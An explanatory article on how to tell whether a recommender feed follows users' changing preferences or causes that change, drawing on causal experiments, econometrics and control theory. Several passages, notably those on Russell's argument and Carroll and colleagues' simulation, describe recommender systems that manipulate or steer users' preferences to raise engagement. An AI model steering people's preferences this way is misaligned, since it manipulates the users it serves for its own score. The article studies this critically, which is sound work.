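# Telling apart an optimizer that tracks changing preferences from one that causes the change

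## What is the difference between following a preference and causing it?

Feeds, recommenders and AI assistants are adaptive systems, which change what they show a person in response to what that person does. Someone who plays a lot of jazz gets more jazz. When a person's choices and a system's outputs drift in the same direction over time, the system may be tracking the person's preferences or causing them to change. It is tracking them if its outputs change because the preferences changed for other reasons. It is causing the change if the preferences would have developed differently had the outputs been different. Advertisers and online platforms have long worked on a similar problem, whether an ad produced a sale or just reached someone who was going to buy anyway, and the experiments they designed may help here.

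In a made-up example, a news app has a personalized feed. In January, political videos get 20% of readers' clicks. By the end of June, they get 35%, and the feed now places far more political videos near the top.

In one case, the change in preferences starts outside the app. An election is approaching, and readers hear about it at work and at dinner, become more interested in politics, and click on political video wherever they come across it. The feed adjusts to their clicks. If the engineers had frozen the feed in January, readers would have become just as interested in politics.

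In the other story, the change starts with the app. Early in the year, the ranking software moves a few political videos up the page, perhaps because some of them did well one weekend. Users who never cared much for politics watch a few, get to know the people and their running quarrels, and want to see what happens next. They click on more political videos, so the software shows them more. With a different feed, most of them would have been about as interested in politics at the end of June as they were in January.

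Clicks can also rise without any change in preferences. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment, describes a feed whose estimate of how much a user likes some category is too low. The feed rarely shows that category, so the user rarely gets a chance to click on it, and the system collects little evidence of its mistake. If something breaks the cycle, clicks jump as the system corrects its estimate, even though the user's taste is the same as before. The app's readers may already have liked political video in January. Clicks therefore can't be treated as preferences. For this problem, a preference is what a person would choose from a fixed set of options with fixed information, regardless of what a particular feed shows them.

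In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) write that once an algorithm keeps learning from its users, it is hard to tell whether the algorithm has learned about the users, the users have changed, or the algorithm has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

### Russell's claim and the 2021 debate

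In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that the algorithms that select social media content change users' preferences. Companies typically design these algorithms to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item presented. The way to do this, Russell wrote, "is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people what they already like. An algorithm can more easily supply what someone will click on if it can predict their choices. Russell argued that people with more extreme political views are more predictable, and he found it hard to imagine what sort of article die-hard centrists would reliably click on. He concluded that an algorithm that learns to maximize clicks learns to modify the user's mind. Among the consequences, he listed the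 resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO.

In April 2021, Zach Freitas-Groff, writing as zdgroff (2021), asked on an online forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* Freitas-Groff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell described, but was surprised by the claim that this was already happening. Making people more predictable seemed hard, and any gain from it should be small compared with the noise in the data and the much easier gain from showing people what they already want to click on. Freitas-Groff also distinguished preferences from information. A recommender that introduces someone to a new YouTube channel may well get clicks on the follow-up videos, but perhaps only because the person hadn't known the channel existed.

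In a sceptical reply, a commenter called reallyeli offered a simpler explanation: people click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks shows it to them. This might make them more radical, which might lead them to click on more of it, without the algorithm having learned anything about changing people.

On the other side, nora argued that Russell's conclusion follows from two conditions. If preferences are malleable in this way, and if recommenders are powerful enough to detect it, then the pressure towards changing people is strong. Nora thought both conditions were probably true. Flodorner pointed out that Facebook had experimented with deep reinforcement learning to adjust its notifications. Reinforcement learning trains a system on rewards that can arrive many steps after an action, so such a system could in principle profit from changing a user now and collecting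 the clicks later. Ozzie Gooen compared recommenders to partisan news channels, which seem to change their viewers over years of exposure, and doubted that anyone can draw a clean line between preferences and information. (On which side of it would a view about abortion fall?)

These are reasonable arguments for taking the hypothesis seriously, but none of them is a measurement. Flodorner's example comes closest to a fact about a deployed system, but it concerns what the system could have learned and gives no evidence about what happened to the users. In a later interview for a World Economic Forum podcast, Russell said that the available data were suggestive but not conclusive, because the companies keep the relevant records to themselves, and that his claim that algorithms have learned to manipulate people rested on mathematical models. Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) wrote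 in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".

### Three claims

Part of the trouble in the 2021 debate is that people were arguing about different things. Russell's passage contains three claims, each of which includes the one before it:

1. **The outputs change preferences.** The app's readers would have ended June with different tastes had the feed shown them different things. This is causing.
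2. **The change raises the system's score.** The score is whatever quantity the system's training pushes upwards. For the news app, suppose it is clicks per visit.
3. **The system selects its outputs because of that gain.** This is steering.

A feed can change its readers' preferences without raising its score. Suppose the news app does give people a taste for politics, but political videos run for twelve minutes and everything else takes two. A reader who used to click on five items per visit now clicks on two and leaves. The change the feed caused has lowered its score. This could easily happen if the feed always chose the item most likely to get the next click.

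Now suppose that the videos are short, and that the new enthusiasts click on seven items per visit where they used to click on five. The score goes up because people changed. But suppose also that the feed ranks items only by the estimated probability that this reader will click on them now, and that nobody tunes it on anything longer-term. What the reader will want next month doesn't affect the ranking, so the extra clicks are an accidental gain. Reallyeli proposed a good test for this case: would training still have selected the same model if extreme content did not make people more predictable? Reallyeli guessed that it would, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term. If that guess is right, the system isn't steering its users, no matter how much they change or how much it gains.

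A feed trained to maximise clicks over six months could behave differently. It might show a political video with a 4% chance of a click instead of a recipe with a 6% chance, because readers in its training data who started on political video clicked more in the following weeks. If those later clicks come from a change in taste, and the feed would have shown the recipe if not for those clicks, the feed is steering readers' preferences.

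Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use three terms that match the three claims fairly well. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would increase performance. It is *revealed* to a learning system if the system would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the system engages in the behaviour. With the short videos, an incentive to change readers is present because changed readers click more, but a feed that takes only the next click into account may never respond to it. Krueger and colleagues add that the behaviour can still occur incidentally after the incentive is removed.

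Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose choices became less random once their preferences moved into certain regions, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. Averaged over 1,000 simulated runs, a recommender trained on long-run engagement scored 7.49, while a myopic one, which optimized only for the immediate response, scored 5.71. When the researchers instead valued the users' choices by their initial preferences, the long-run recommender scored −0.08 and the myopic one 1.99. Both recommenders shifted preferences in the same direction, though the myopic one did so much less. Preferences can therefore shift a fair amount even under a system that gives no weight to future gains.

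Carroll and colleagues say that they chose the set-up so that a long-run recommender would act on its incentive, and that not all real settings need have this property. The simulation shows that steering is possible under those conditions, but it doesn't show how common steering is. A news item from CITRIS, a University of California research institute, nevertheless reported the study as revealing that certain recommender systems "try to manipulate user preferences". A reader could easily conclude that the study had observed a real feed steering its users.

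Steering doesn't require a system to understand what it is doing. In the podcast interview, Russell described a social media algorithm that represents each person as a click history. It has no explicit objective to radicalize anyone, and the polarization is a by-product of a policy that maximizes clicks over the long term. SamClarke, another participant in the 2021 debate, thought for similar reasons that it didn't matter whether a model radicalizes people "intentionally". Some definitions require more, such as one quoted in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), on which a system has intent if it "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects an objective. Steering requires only that the gain explains the selection, which is already hard to establish.

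Causing a preference to change is not always bad. People take courses and ask friends for book recommendations partly to change their tastes. Ashton and Franklin give the example of someone who dislikes mushrooms and wishes they didn't. A recommender that got this person to like mushrooms would have caused a welcome change. To separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, researchers would need to know what people want their own preferences to be, which a causal experiment alone won't show.

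### What an experiment compares

Freitas-Groff suggested exposing one group of people to a recommender and keeping another group away from it, then putting both groups in the same environment to see whether the first has become more predictable. In an experiment like this, the people who get the thing being studied are the treatment group, and those who get the alternative are the control group. For the news app, the treatment could be the adaptive feed, and the control could be a feed that keeps its January mix of topics.

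The control group stands in for a counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people under a different treatment. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (2026) gives an example from music streaming. A fan who checks an artist's new releases every week will find the new album with or without a recommendation. If the service recommends it and the fan plays it, the recommendation looks like a success but has changed nothing. Nobody can observe the same fan both with and without the recommendation, so the service has to look at other people from whom it withheld the recommendation.

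The choice of comparison group matters a great deal. If readers chose their own feed, the politically keen ones might pick the adaptive version, and they would have watched more political video anyway. This is confounding, which *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) describes as an unmeasured feature influencing both the treatment and the outcome. Assigning feeds at random deals with this problem. With enough readers, the two groups are then alike on average, even in respects that nobody recorded, and the election reaches both equally. Online platforms routinely run such comparisons, called A/B tests. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) describes them as the standard way to evaluate algorithmic changes, but warns that they can mislead when the system learns from the people in the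 experiment.

Suppose the news app assigns 100,000 readers at random, half to each feed. At the end of June it offers everyone the same menu of videos, with the same descriptions. Readers in both groups would have picked political video 20% of the time in January. Now the control group picks it 28% of the time and the treatment group 32%. The rise in clicks on the adaptive feed, from 20% to 35%, then splits up as follows:

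| Part of the 15-point rise | Points | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences that would have changed under the January feed too | 8 | 28 − 20 |
| Preferences that changed because of the adaptive feed | 4 | 32 − 28 |
| Clicks on the adaptive feed beyond what the common menu shows | 3 | 35 − 32 |

So the feed both followed readers' changing preferences and changed them. The election moved readers by 8 points, assuming nothing else contributed, and the feed could follow that shift without having caused it. The feed also moved them by another 4 points. That 4-point effect comes from a half-year with an election, and the same feed might have less effect in a quiet one, when readers have less reason to care about what it shows them.

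The 4 points are also an average effect. Every reader may have shifted slightly, or one in ten may have shifted by 40 points and the rest not at all, which would be much more worrying. The feed may even have pushed some readers towards politics and put others off it. The experiment can compare averages for subgroups, such as younger and older readers, but it can't show what the feed did to any particular person.

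Finally, a design identifies a quantity if it would determine that quantity given unlimited data. Watching clicks rise from 20% to 35% on a feed that everyone uses doesn't identify the feed's effect, and adding ten million readers wouldn't help, because the rise is consistent with both the election explanation and the feed explanation. Random assignment does identify the average effect of getting one feed instead of the other, provided that readers in one group don't affect those in the other, but it doesn't identify steering. Reallyeli objected at the time that Freitas-Groff's experiment wouldn't prove anything about the algorithm's "intentions". A feed optimized only for the next click and a feed optimized to make readers click more in the future could both produce the same 4-point difference.

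## Why can usage records not tell the two apart?

A news app has records of what it showed its readers and what they clicked on. Without further assumptions, nobody can work out from those records whether the feed follows readers' preferences or causes them to change, however many readers the app has. Using the records would be much easier than running experiments, which take months.

### Two models with the same records

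Usage records would be most informative if clicks revealed exactly how much political video readers want, so suppose they do. Let *w* be the percentage of political video readers want in their feed, and *s* the percentage the feed shows them. Readers start the year wanting 20%, and the feed always shows them 5 points more than they currently want, so *s* = *w* + 5.

In the tracking model, an election is approaching, and readers want 2.5 points more political video each month whatever the feed shows them:

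*w* next month = *w* + 2.5

In the causing model there is no election, but people acquire a taste for what they see. Each month, *w* moves by half the gap between what the feed shows and what readers want:

*w* next month = *w* + 0.5 × (*s* − *w*)

The gap is always 5 points, so half of it is always 2.5 points, and both models produce the same six months.

| Months since the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
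|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted, in both models | 20 | 22.5 | 25 | 27.5 | 30 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Shown, in both models | 25 | 27.5 | 30 | 32.5 | 35 | 37.5 | 40 |
| Wanted with a frozen feed, tracking model | 20 | 22.5 | 25 | 27.5 | 30 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Wanted with a frozen feed, causing model | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The app's records contain only the first two rows. The other two rows show what would have happened if the engineers had frozen the feed at 20% from the start. Readers in the tracking model still end up wanting 35%, while readers in the causing model stay at 20% because the feed always matches what they want. The adaptive feed therefore raised readers' interest in politics by 15 points in the causing model and had no effect on it in the tracking model.

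A more uneven history wouldn't help tell the models apart. If a scandal adds 3 points to *w* in March, the feed adds 3 points to *s*, the gap is still 5, and both models still predict a rise of 2.5 points in April.

The records also fit a blend of the two explanations, in which *w* rises each month by *a* points for outside reasons and by a fraction *b* of the gap. Any *a* and *b* with *a* + 5*b* = 2.5 fit perfectly. If *a* is 1.25 and *b* is 0.25, half of each month's rise comes from outside and half from the feed. With the feed frozen at 20%, readers in this blend end up at about 24%, well short of the midpoint between 20% and 35%, because the frozen feed keeps pulling them back toward 20%.

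The causing model is plausible because psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, an effect known as mere exposure. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) represent this effect by moving a user's preferences a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever the recommender shows. The causing model does the same, with a fraction of one half. In one experiment they cite, each additional viewing raised people's ratings of a product's proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. They also model hedonic adaptation, in which preferences drift back to a personal baseline regardless of what the recommender shows. They didn't test these models on data from a deployed recommender.

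Curmei and colleagues also point out that Passino and colleagues, who modelled changing tastes in music, used the same equation as the one for mere exposure, but only as a mathematical description, a moving average. An analyst can use this equation either to summarize what someone has been listening to or to claim that the listening changed them, and a good fit doesn't favour either reading.

Good predictions from a system that assumes fixed tastes also don't show whether the system is changing those tastes. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) analysed a recommender that treats preferences as constant while its users' preferences drift towards its recommendations. Under certain conditions, the recommender still learns what the users like.

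### Timing

In the table, the feed shows 25% political video at the start, and readers come to want that much two months later. The same two-month lead appears in the tracking model, because a good forecaster also adjusts the feed before clicks change, so the lead doesn't show that the feed caused the shift. The app may have records from the last election, or readers in one region may take up politics a few weeks before everyone else. Supermarkets similarly put out charcoal before the first hot weekend because they expect the warm weather.

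The feed can still influence readers' preferences when their clicks change before its recommendations do. Suppose a scandal gets readers interested in politics, the feed starts showing them more political video a month later, and their interest would have faded by spring if it hadn't. The feed then caused readers to want more political video in June than they otherwise would have.

### Lack of overlap

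An analyst looking at individual readers would ideally compare two people with the same history, one of whom saw 25% political video and the other 35%. But if the feed computes what to show from each person's history without any randomness, no such pair exists, because two people with the same history see the same thing. In the example, the readers who see 35% are always those who already want 30%.

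Statisticians call this a lack of overlap. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study it for predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. A bank that considers someone likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank's prediction is a fixed function of the applicant's features, applicants with the same features always get the same prediction. A model based only on the features then fits the data as well as the true model does. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect of the prediction isn't identifiable from such data, and they compare the problem to regression on two perfectly correlated variables.

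They also added simulated effects of this kind to US census data on income. When the predictor was a fixed function of people's features, including the predictor's recorded predictions as an input made a model worse at anticipating outcomes under a new predictor.

An analyst may not notice anything wrong until the system changes. In the causing model, the forecasting rule "add 2.5 points" is always right while the adaptive feed runs. Once the engineers freeze the feed at 20%, the rule predicts 22.5% for the first month, but the actual figure is 20%. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that this kind of error grows with the strength of the effect and with the distance between the old system's outputs and the new one's. Here the strength is 0.5 and the outputs differ by 5 points, so the error is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points.

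Real records are patchier than this, and an analyst will often find readers who look alike but saw different things. The feed probably treated them differently because of information missing from the analysis, such as their location or the accounts they follow. That information may also be related to their tastes, which would again confound the comparison. Adding everything the feed used to the analysis removes the confounding, but it also removes the overlap, because readers who then still look alike will have seen the same things.

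### Habit or stable taste

Economists faced this problem long before feeds existed. People who have been unemployed are more likely than others to be unemployed later. Unemployment may itself damage their prospects, or some people may be more prone to it. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, Heckman (1981) calls the effect of the past experience itself, such as a habit, true state dependence. He calls the dependence spurious when the past only looks influential because it reflects lasting differences between people, such as stable tastes.

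Heckman explains the difference with urns. Each person repeatedly draws a ball from their own urn of red and black balls, and a red draw means that the event happens. If all urns start the same and each red draw adds more red balls, the event makes itself more likely to happen again, as in the causing model. Now suppose instead that after every draw, whatever its colour, someone swaps some of the balls for random new ones. The contents still change, but the draws don't cause the change, as in the tracking model. Past draws still help predict later ones, because some of the old balls remain.

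Heckman studied the employment of married American women using a statistical model that allowed for both explanations. In the older group, aged 45 to 59, roughly 80% worked in all three years of the panels or in none. After he accounted for differences between the women, past work still made current work more likely in this group, but the effect was weak for younger women. He found that methods that handled these differences badly "dramatically overstate" the effect of past employment. The same mistake in an analysis of usage records would make a feed look much more influential than it is.

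Economists still haven't solved the problem. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) notes that state dependence, correlated random influences and changing types of people all produce persistence, and that rejecting its model of stable types wouldn't show which of the three was responsible.

### Influence or similarity

Friends tend to behave alike, which may be because they influence each other, because they became friends through being alike, or because they share the same surroundings. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate this by asking why Ian might jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Joey's example may have inspired him. They may have become friends through a love of roller coasters, and the same thrill-seeking may lead both to jump. Or they may both be standing on a bridge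 that is falling down. In the news app example, the election is a shared circumstance of this last kind. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes both similarity between friends and shared surroundings as sources of confounding that are almost always present and especially hard to deal with.

Suppose Ian and Joey are friends, and that unrecorded traits affect both whom people befriend and what they do. Joey's past behaviour then gives some information about Joey's traits and, because the two are friends, about Ian's traits, which affect what Ian does next. So Joey's past behaviour predicts Ian's future behaviour even if neither has ever influenced the other. Shalizi and Thomas prove that influence isn't identifiable in this situation without strong assumptions.

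Christakis and Fowler, who had studied the apparent spread of obesity among friends, had proposed a way around this. Some friendships are one-sided: Ian names Joey as a friend, but Joey doesn't name Ian. If Joey's past predicts Ian's future better than the other way round, influence seems a likely explanation. Shalizi and Thomas tested the argument on 5,000 simulated networks of 400 people who never influenced each other. People with similar hidden traits were more likely to become friends, they preferred to name friends near the middle of the range, and the trait determined how fast each person's outcome rose. In about 77% of the networks, the estimates were lopsided in the direction that would suggest influence. (Timing fails here too, since the simulation used friends' earlier outcomes to predict later ones.)

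One remedy is to record the traits that influence who befriends whom. An earlier study of how an online service spread among users of an instant messenger had matched people on 46 characteristics, and Shalizi and Thomas still worried about traits it had left out. A company can do better with its own feed, because it can log every input to the ranking. But a feed with no randomness gives two people with the same traits the same videos, whereas chance can give them different friends.

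### Closed loops

Control engineers have perhaps the closest version of the problem. They often need to estimate how a process behaves while a regulator is controlling it, since switching the regulator off could be dangerous or stop production. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, give this example:

*y*(*t*) + *a*·*y*(*t*−1) = *b*·*u*(*t*−1) + *e*(*t*)

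*u*(*t*) = *g*·*y*(*t*)

Here *y* is the output of the process, *u* is the input that the regulator sets, *e* is noise and *g* is the strength of the regulator's response. The engineers want to know *a* and *b*. But for any number γ, they can replace *a* with *a* + γ*g* and *b* with *b* + γ, and the new values fit equally well because the two changes cancel. Knowing *g* doesn't help.

Suppose a room is 10 degrees too cold and its thermostat sets the heater to 4. In an hour the room recovers 1 degree by itself and the heater adds 2, so the room ends up 7 degrees too cold. A second room starts at the same temperature with the same heater setting. Its heater is broken, but it recovers 3 degrees by itself, so it also ends up 7 degrees too cold. (In the equation, *g* is −0.4 in both rooms, *a* is −0.9 in the first and −0.7 in the second, and *b* is 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second.) The two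 rooms produce the same temperatures and heater settings hour after hour.

An engineer can tell the rooms apart by switching between two thermostats with different values of *g*, or by disturbing the heater from outside. Similarly, the news app could cut the extra political video from 5 points to 1. Readers in the causing model would then move by only 0.5 points a month, while readers in the tracking model would still move by 2.5. The campaign might go quiet in the same month, so experimenters prefer to pick the times at random.

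Gustavsson and colleagues show that standard estimation methods work in a number of closed-loop cases and that feedback need not make the estimates less accurate. But feedback can still cause problems, because it correlates a system's inputs with measurement noise, which biases the usual estimators. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for neural networks to address this bias.

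### What analysts can recover from records

Information from outside the usage records can distinguish the two. In the thermostat equations, engineers who already know *a* can estimate *b*. For the news app, the equivalent of *a* is the rate at which readers' interest would have grown without the app. If a poll of people who don't use the app found their interest in political video rising by 2.5 points a month, the tracking model would look right. But the people polled would have to resemble the app's readers and not have been influenced by them. Companies rarely have a figure like this. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (2025) warns that developers typically don't know whether, when or how far natural changes occur in their data, which mix users' behaviour, changes to the system and outside events.

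Analysts can also assume that some things stay constant. Torgovitsky (2019), in *Nonparametric Inference on State Dependence in Unemployment*, considers whether each person would have a job now if they had been employed in the previous period, and whether they would if they had not. Without assumptions, employment records are always consistent both with past unemployment having no effect and with it accounting for all the persistence in unemployment. Torgovitsky then adds a stationarity assumption, roughly that the pattern of these hypothetical responses doesn't shift over time. He estimates that the effect of past unemployment, called state dependence, then accounts for at least 30–40% of the persistence in unemployment over four months among American men with a high-school education. Stationarity would be a bad assumption for a news app in an election year, because an approaching election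 shifts how people respond.

Other assumptions concern the shape of the relationships. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give an example in which a feature's direct effect on the outcome is linear, but the prediction also depends on the feature's square. Any curve in the outcomes must then come from the prediction, so the analyst can work out the prediction's effect. If the direct effect is curved as well, the analyst will wrongly attribute that curve to the prediction. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) separates state dependence from lasting differences between people even when past outcomes affect present conditions. But it has to assume that the probabilities follow a logit formula and that feedback reaches back only one period, while many feeds use much longer histories.

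Thresholds require less. Suppose the app adds a politics tab for anyone who has clicked on ten political videos. Readers with nine clicks and readers with ten are nearly alike, but only the latter get the tab, so a sudden difference between them later is probably the tab's effect. This comparison only works for readers close to the threshold. To estimate the effect on someone with no political clicks or two hundred, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues must also assume that the effect of the system's output adds to the effect of the person's features.

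Sometimes an outside event supplies the disturbance. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) used Amazon browsing records to study products whose traffic suddenly jumped. If demand for the items recommended alongside them did not jump too, the extra clicks on those items should be due to the recommendations. The recommendations caused only about a quarter of the click-throughs on these products. Presumably most of the other shoppers would have found the items anyway. Crediting the recommender with every click would therefore have overstated its effect on these products about fourfold. However, the method covers one product at a time, and Sharma and colleagues expect it to overestimate the recommender's overall impact. It also measures only clicks, so it cannot show whether a shopper who bought a tent after a recommendation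 had wanted one all along.

Finally, some systems already contain randomness, for instance because their designers add noise to protect privacy. If the news app's feed varied at random between 4 and 6 points above what readers want, and the app logged the variation, the following month's rise would vary between 2 and 3 points in the causing model and stay at 2.5 in the tracking model. The analyst could then tell what small changes do over a month, but would still need a model of how preferences develop to predict the effect of six months on a very different feed. Carroll and colleagues learned such a model from logs in simulation.

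## What counts as a changed preference, and compared with what?

Random variation in a feed can show that the feed changed what readers click on. To show that it changed what they want, researchers also need a measure of preferences that doesn't just count clicks. They also have to decide what the control group gets instead of the feed, because how much influence the feed appears to have can depend on the alternative.

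### Clicks can change while preferences stay the same

Suppose that in April the news app loses its licence to show football highlights. Football fans still open it at lunchtime, and they click on political videos because there isn't much else. Their clicks have changed because their options have. If the highlights came back, most of these fans would stop clicking on political videos the same day.

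Habit can also change what people click without changing what they prefer. A reader taps the top video every morning. That video used to be about the weather, but in March the engineers put politics there, and the reader's clicks on politics went up. If the same videos appeared in a random order, this reader would still look for the weather.

Saved settings are easy to overlook, and they can keep affecting what people click on after their interests change. Suppose a reader follows four political commentators during a scandal in February, then loses interest by April. The app keeps putting the commentators near the top, and the reader keeps clicking on some of them. Giving everyone the same ranking software at the end of an experiment wouldn't remove this effect, because the follows would still be saved in the reader's account. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction,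 and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, point out that many studies of ranking algorithms don't take into account whom users follow. For example, later studies found that people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, though researchers had often suspected YouTube's recommendations.

Finally, a reader may just learn from the feed that something exists, as in Freitas-Groff's YouTube example. They might, for instance, discover a dry weekly programme about parliament that they would always have enjoyed.

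Information seems to matter a lot in practice. MovieLens is a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't host them. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, took the 750 films the site ranked highest for each user and randomly divided them into three groups. For six months, the site could recommend films from the first group. It never recommended films from the second, but surveys asked users how good they expected some of those films to be, which at least brought the films to mind. The third group was a control. More than 1,000 users took part, and they watched 1.2% of the control films. The survey questions raised that share by 0.2 percentage points, and recommendations raised it by 1.8.

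Most of the effect of a recommendation therefore came from more than reminding users that the film existed. When users were very unsure about a film, a recommendation made them surer and moved their expectations closer to the site's predicted rating. It also made them 4.5 percentage points more likely to open the film's details page, from a base of 1.2%, whereas the survey questions had no effect on how often they opened it. A user who has always liked slow Swedish dramas may simply have learned that this film is one. Watching a film also changed what users believed about similar films, so one recommendation could lead to several later views without any change in taste. But Aridor and colleagues assume that each user's tastes are fixed, so they treat any change as a change in belief.

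Some experiments on digital songs are harder to explain this way. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, showed people recommendations for songs and asked what they would pay. In the first experiment, the recommendations were assigned at random, so they carried no information about which songs a participant would like. In the second, the researchers added errors to a real system's recommendations. Both times, the recommendations affected what people were willing to pay. The University of Minnesota's Carlson School of Management puts the effect at 10–15% for each extra star on a five-star scale.

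Participants may have trusted the star ratings because they didn't know the songs, so in the third experiment they had to listen to a sample just before naming a price. The recommendations still had an effect, even though someone who has just heard a song shouldn't need a rating to know whether they like it. The rating may have worked as an anchor, a number that shifts people's own estimates towards it. Naming a higher price today also doesn't show that someone will choose that song, or others like it, next week.

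### Engagement and what people want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl, concluding that the guest loves chips, when the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. A platform that treats engagement as a sign of what people want can make the same mistake, even if its only goal is to make them happy.

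In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the thoughtful side decides whether to stay. Once the thoughtful side has had enough, it gets nothing from further items. It also decides whether to open the app at all, and it knows what the impulsive side is like.

Suppose a reader wants five videos per visit on average, each worth 1.5, and the time spent watching each one would be worth 1 elsewhere. The five videos give a net gain of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, and each extra video is a net loss of 1. If the reader's impulsive side accepts a fraction *p* of videos, the reader watches *p*/(1 − *p*) extra ones on average.

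| Share of videos that trigger the impulse | Extra videos | Length of visit | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 3/4 | 3 | 8 | −0.5 |

The reader's preferences are the same in all three rows. The second row would do better than the first in an A/B test because visits are longer. In the third row, the reader would lose out by visiting, so the thoughtful side stops opening the app and engagement falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why heavy users sometimes quit abruptly.

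The argument assumes that the thoughtful side's preferences are the real ones, which is sometimes doubtful, since people can also judge their own pleasures too harshly. Not every impulse is harmful, either. Kleinberg and colleagues compare some content to salad, which a host can safely refill. But their model does show that a platform can't tell from engagement data alone whether its content is more like chips or salad.

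### Better measures

The experiment on the news app offered everyone the same menu of videos in June, which deals with differences in options. Showing the menu outside the app, in random order, should also limit the influence of followed accounts and the habit of tapping the top video. Differences in information are harder to remove. Even if everyone sees the same descriptions, readers of the adaptive feed may already know which commentators are funny after six months of watching. Researchers could use new programmes that nobody has seen, or let everyone watch a sample of each video first. Readers might still pick the political video on impulse, so it may help to have them choose in the morning what they will watch in the evening.

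Researchers can also measure preferences with surveys outside the platform. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Users saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it. The ranking selected angrier tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and tweets more hostile to the other political side (by 0.24). Users didn't prefer the political tweets it selected, although earlier randomized experiments at Twitter had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. This is good evidence that engagement and stated preferences can differ, but it doesn't show whether the ranking changed either of them over time.

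Asking people what they want can also affect their answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose, rate or price the same options, and on the order of the questions. An experiment should therefore ask both groups the same questions in the same way. The questions will then probably affect both groups similarly, although the effect could still differ if one group has thought more about politics.

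Readers are less likely to answer carelessly when their choice has real consequences. The app could give them a free month of the channel they choose instead of asking which one they would hypothetically like. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, argue for measuring preferences this way because people have little reason to take hypothetical choices or rating scales seriously, and their answers may be very noisy.

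Noise is also a reason to measure preferences more than once. Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, had people rank fifteen art prints twice in one session. In a group of 40 whose two rankings they compared, nobody produced exactly the same ranking twice, though the rankings were highly correlated (0.86 on average). With only one measurement before and one after, a researcher can easily mistake this random variation for a changed preference. The variation should be equal on average across randomly assigned groups, but it may differ between groups that people sort themselves into by their choices.

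### The free-choice experiments

Psychologists made this mistake for decades. In 1956, Jack Brehm introduced what became known as the free-choice design. Participants rate or rank some objects, choose between two, and then rate or rank them all again. The chosen object usually goes up and the rejected one goes down. Psychologists took this as evidence that choosing an object makes people like it more, because people feel uncomfortable about the good points of the one they rejected.

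Chen and Risen argued that the design would produce this result even if nobody's preferences changed. A first ranking is an imperfect measure of what someone likes. The choice reveals more about what they liked all along, which helps predict the second ranking.

They explain this with fruit. Suppose a child gives an apple, a banana and a cherry the same rating, but actually likes them in some definite order. There are six possible orders. If the child then picks the apple over the banana, three are left:

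- apple, banana, cherry
- apple, cherry, banana
- cherry, apple, banana

The child prefers the cherry to the banana in two of these three orders. If the orders are equally likely, a child who now chooses between those two should pick the banana only a third of the time. Egan, Santos and Bloom ran an experiment like this with four-year-olds, who picked the previously rejected item 37% of the time, compared with 53% for children who hadn't made a first choice. The 37% is close to the third expected if preferences are stable, though it looks like a changed preference to anyone who expects 50%.

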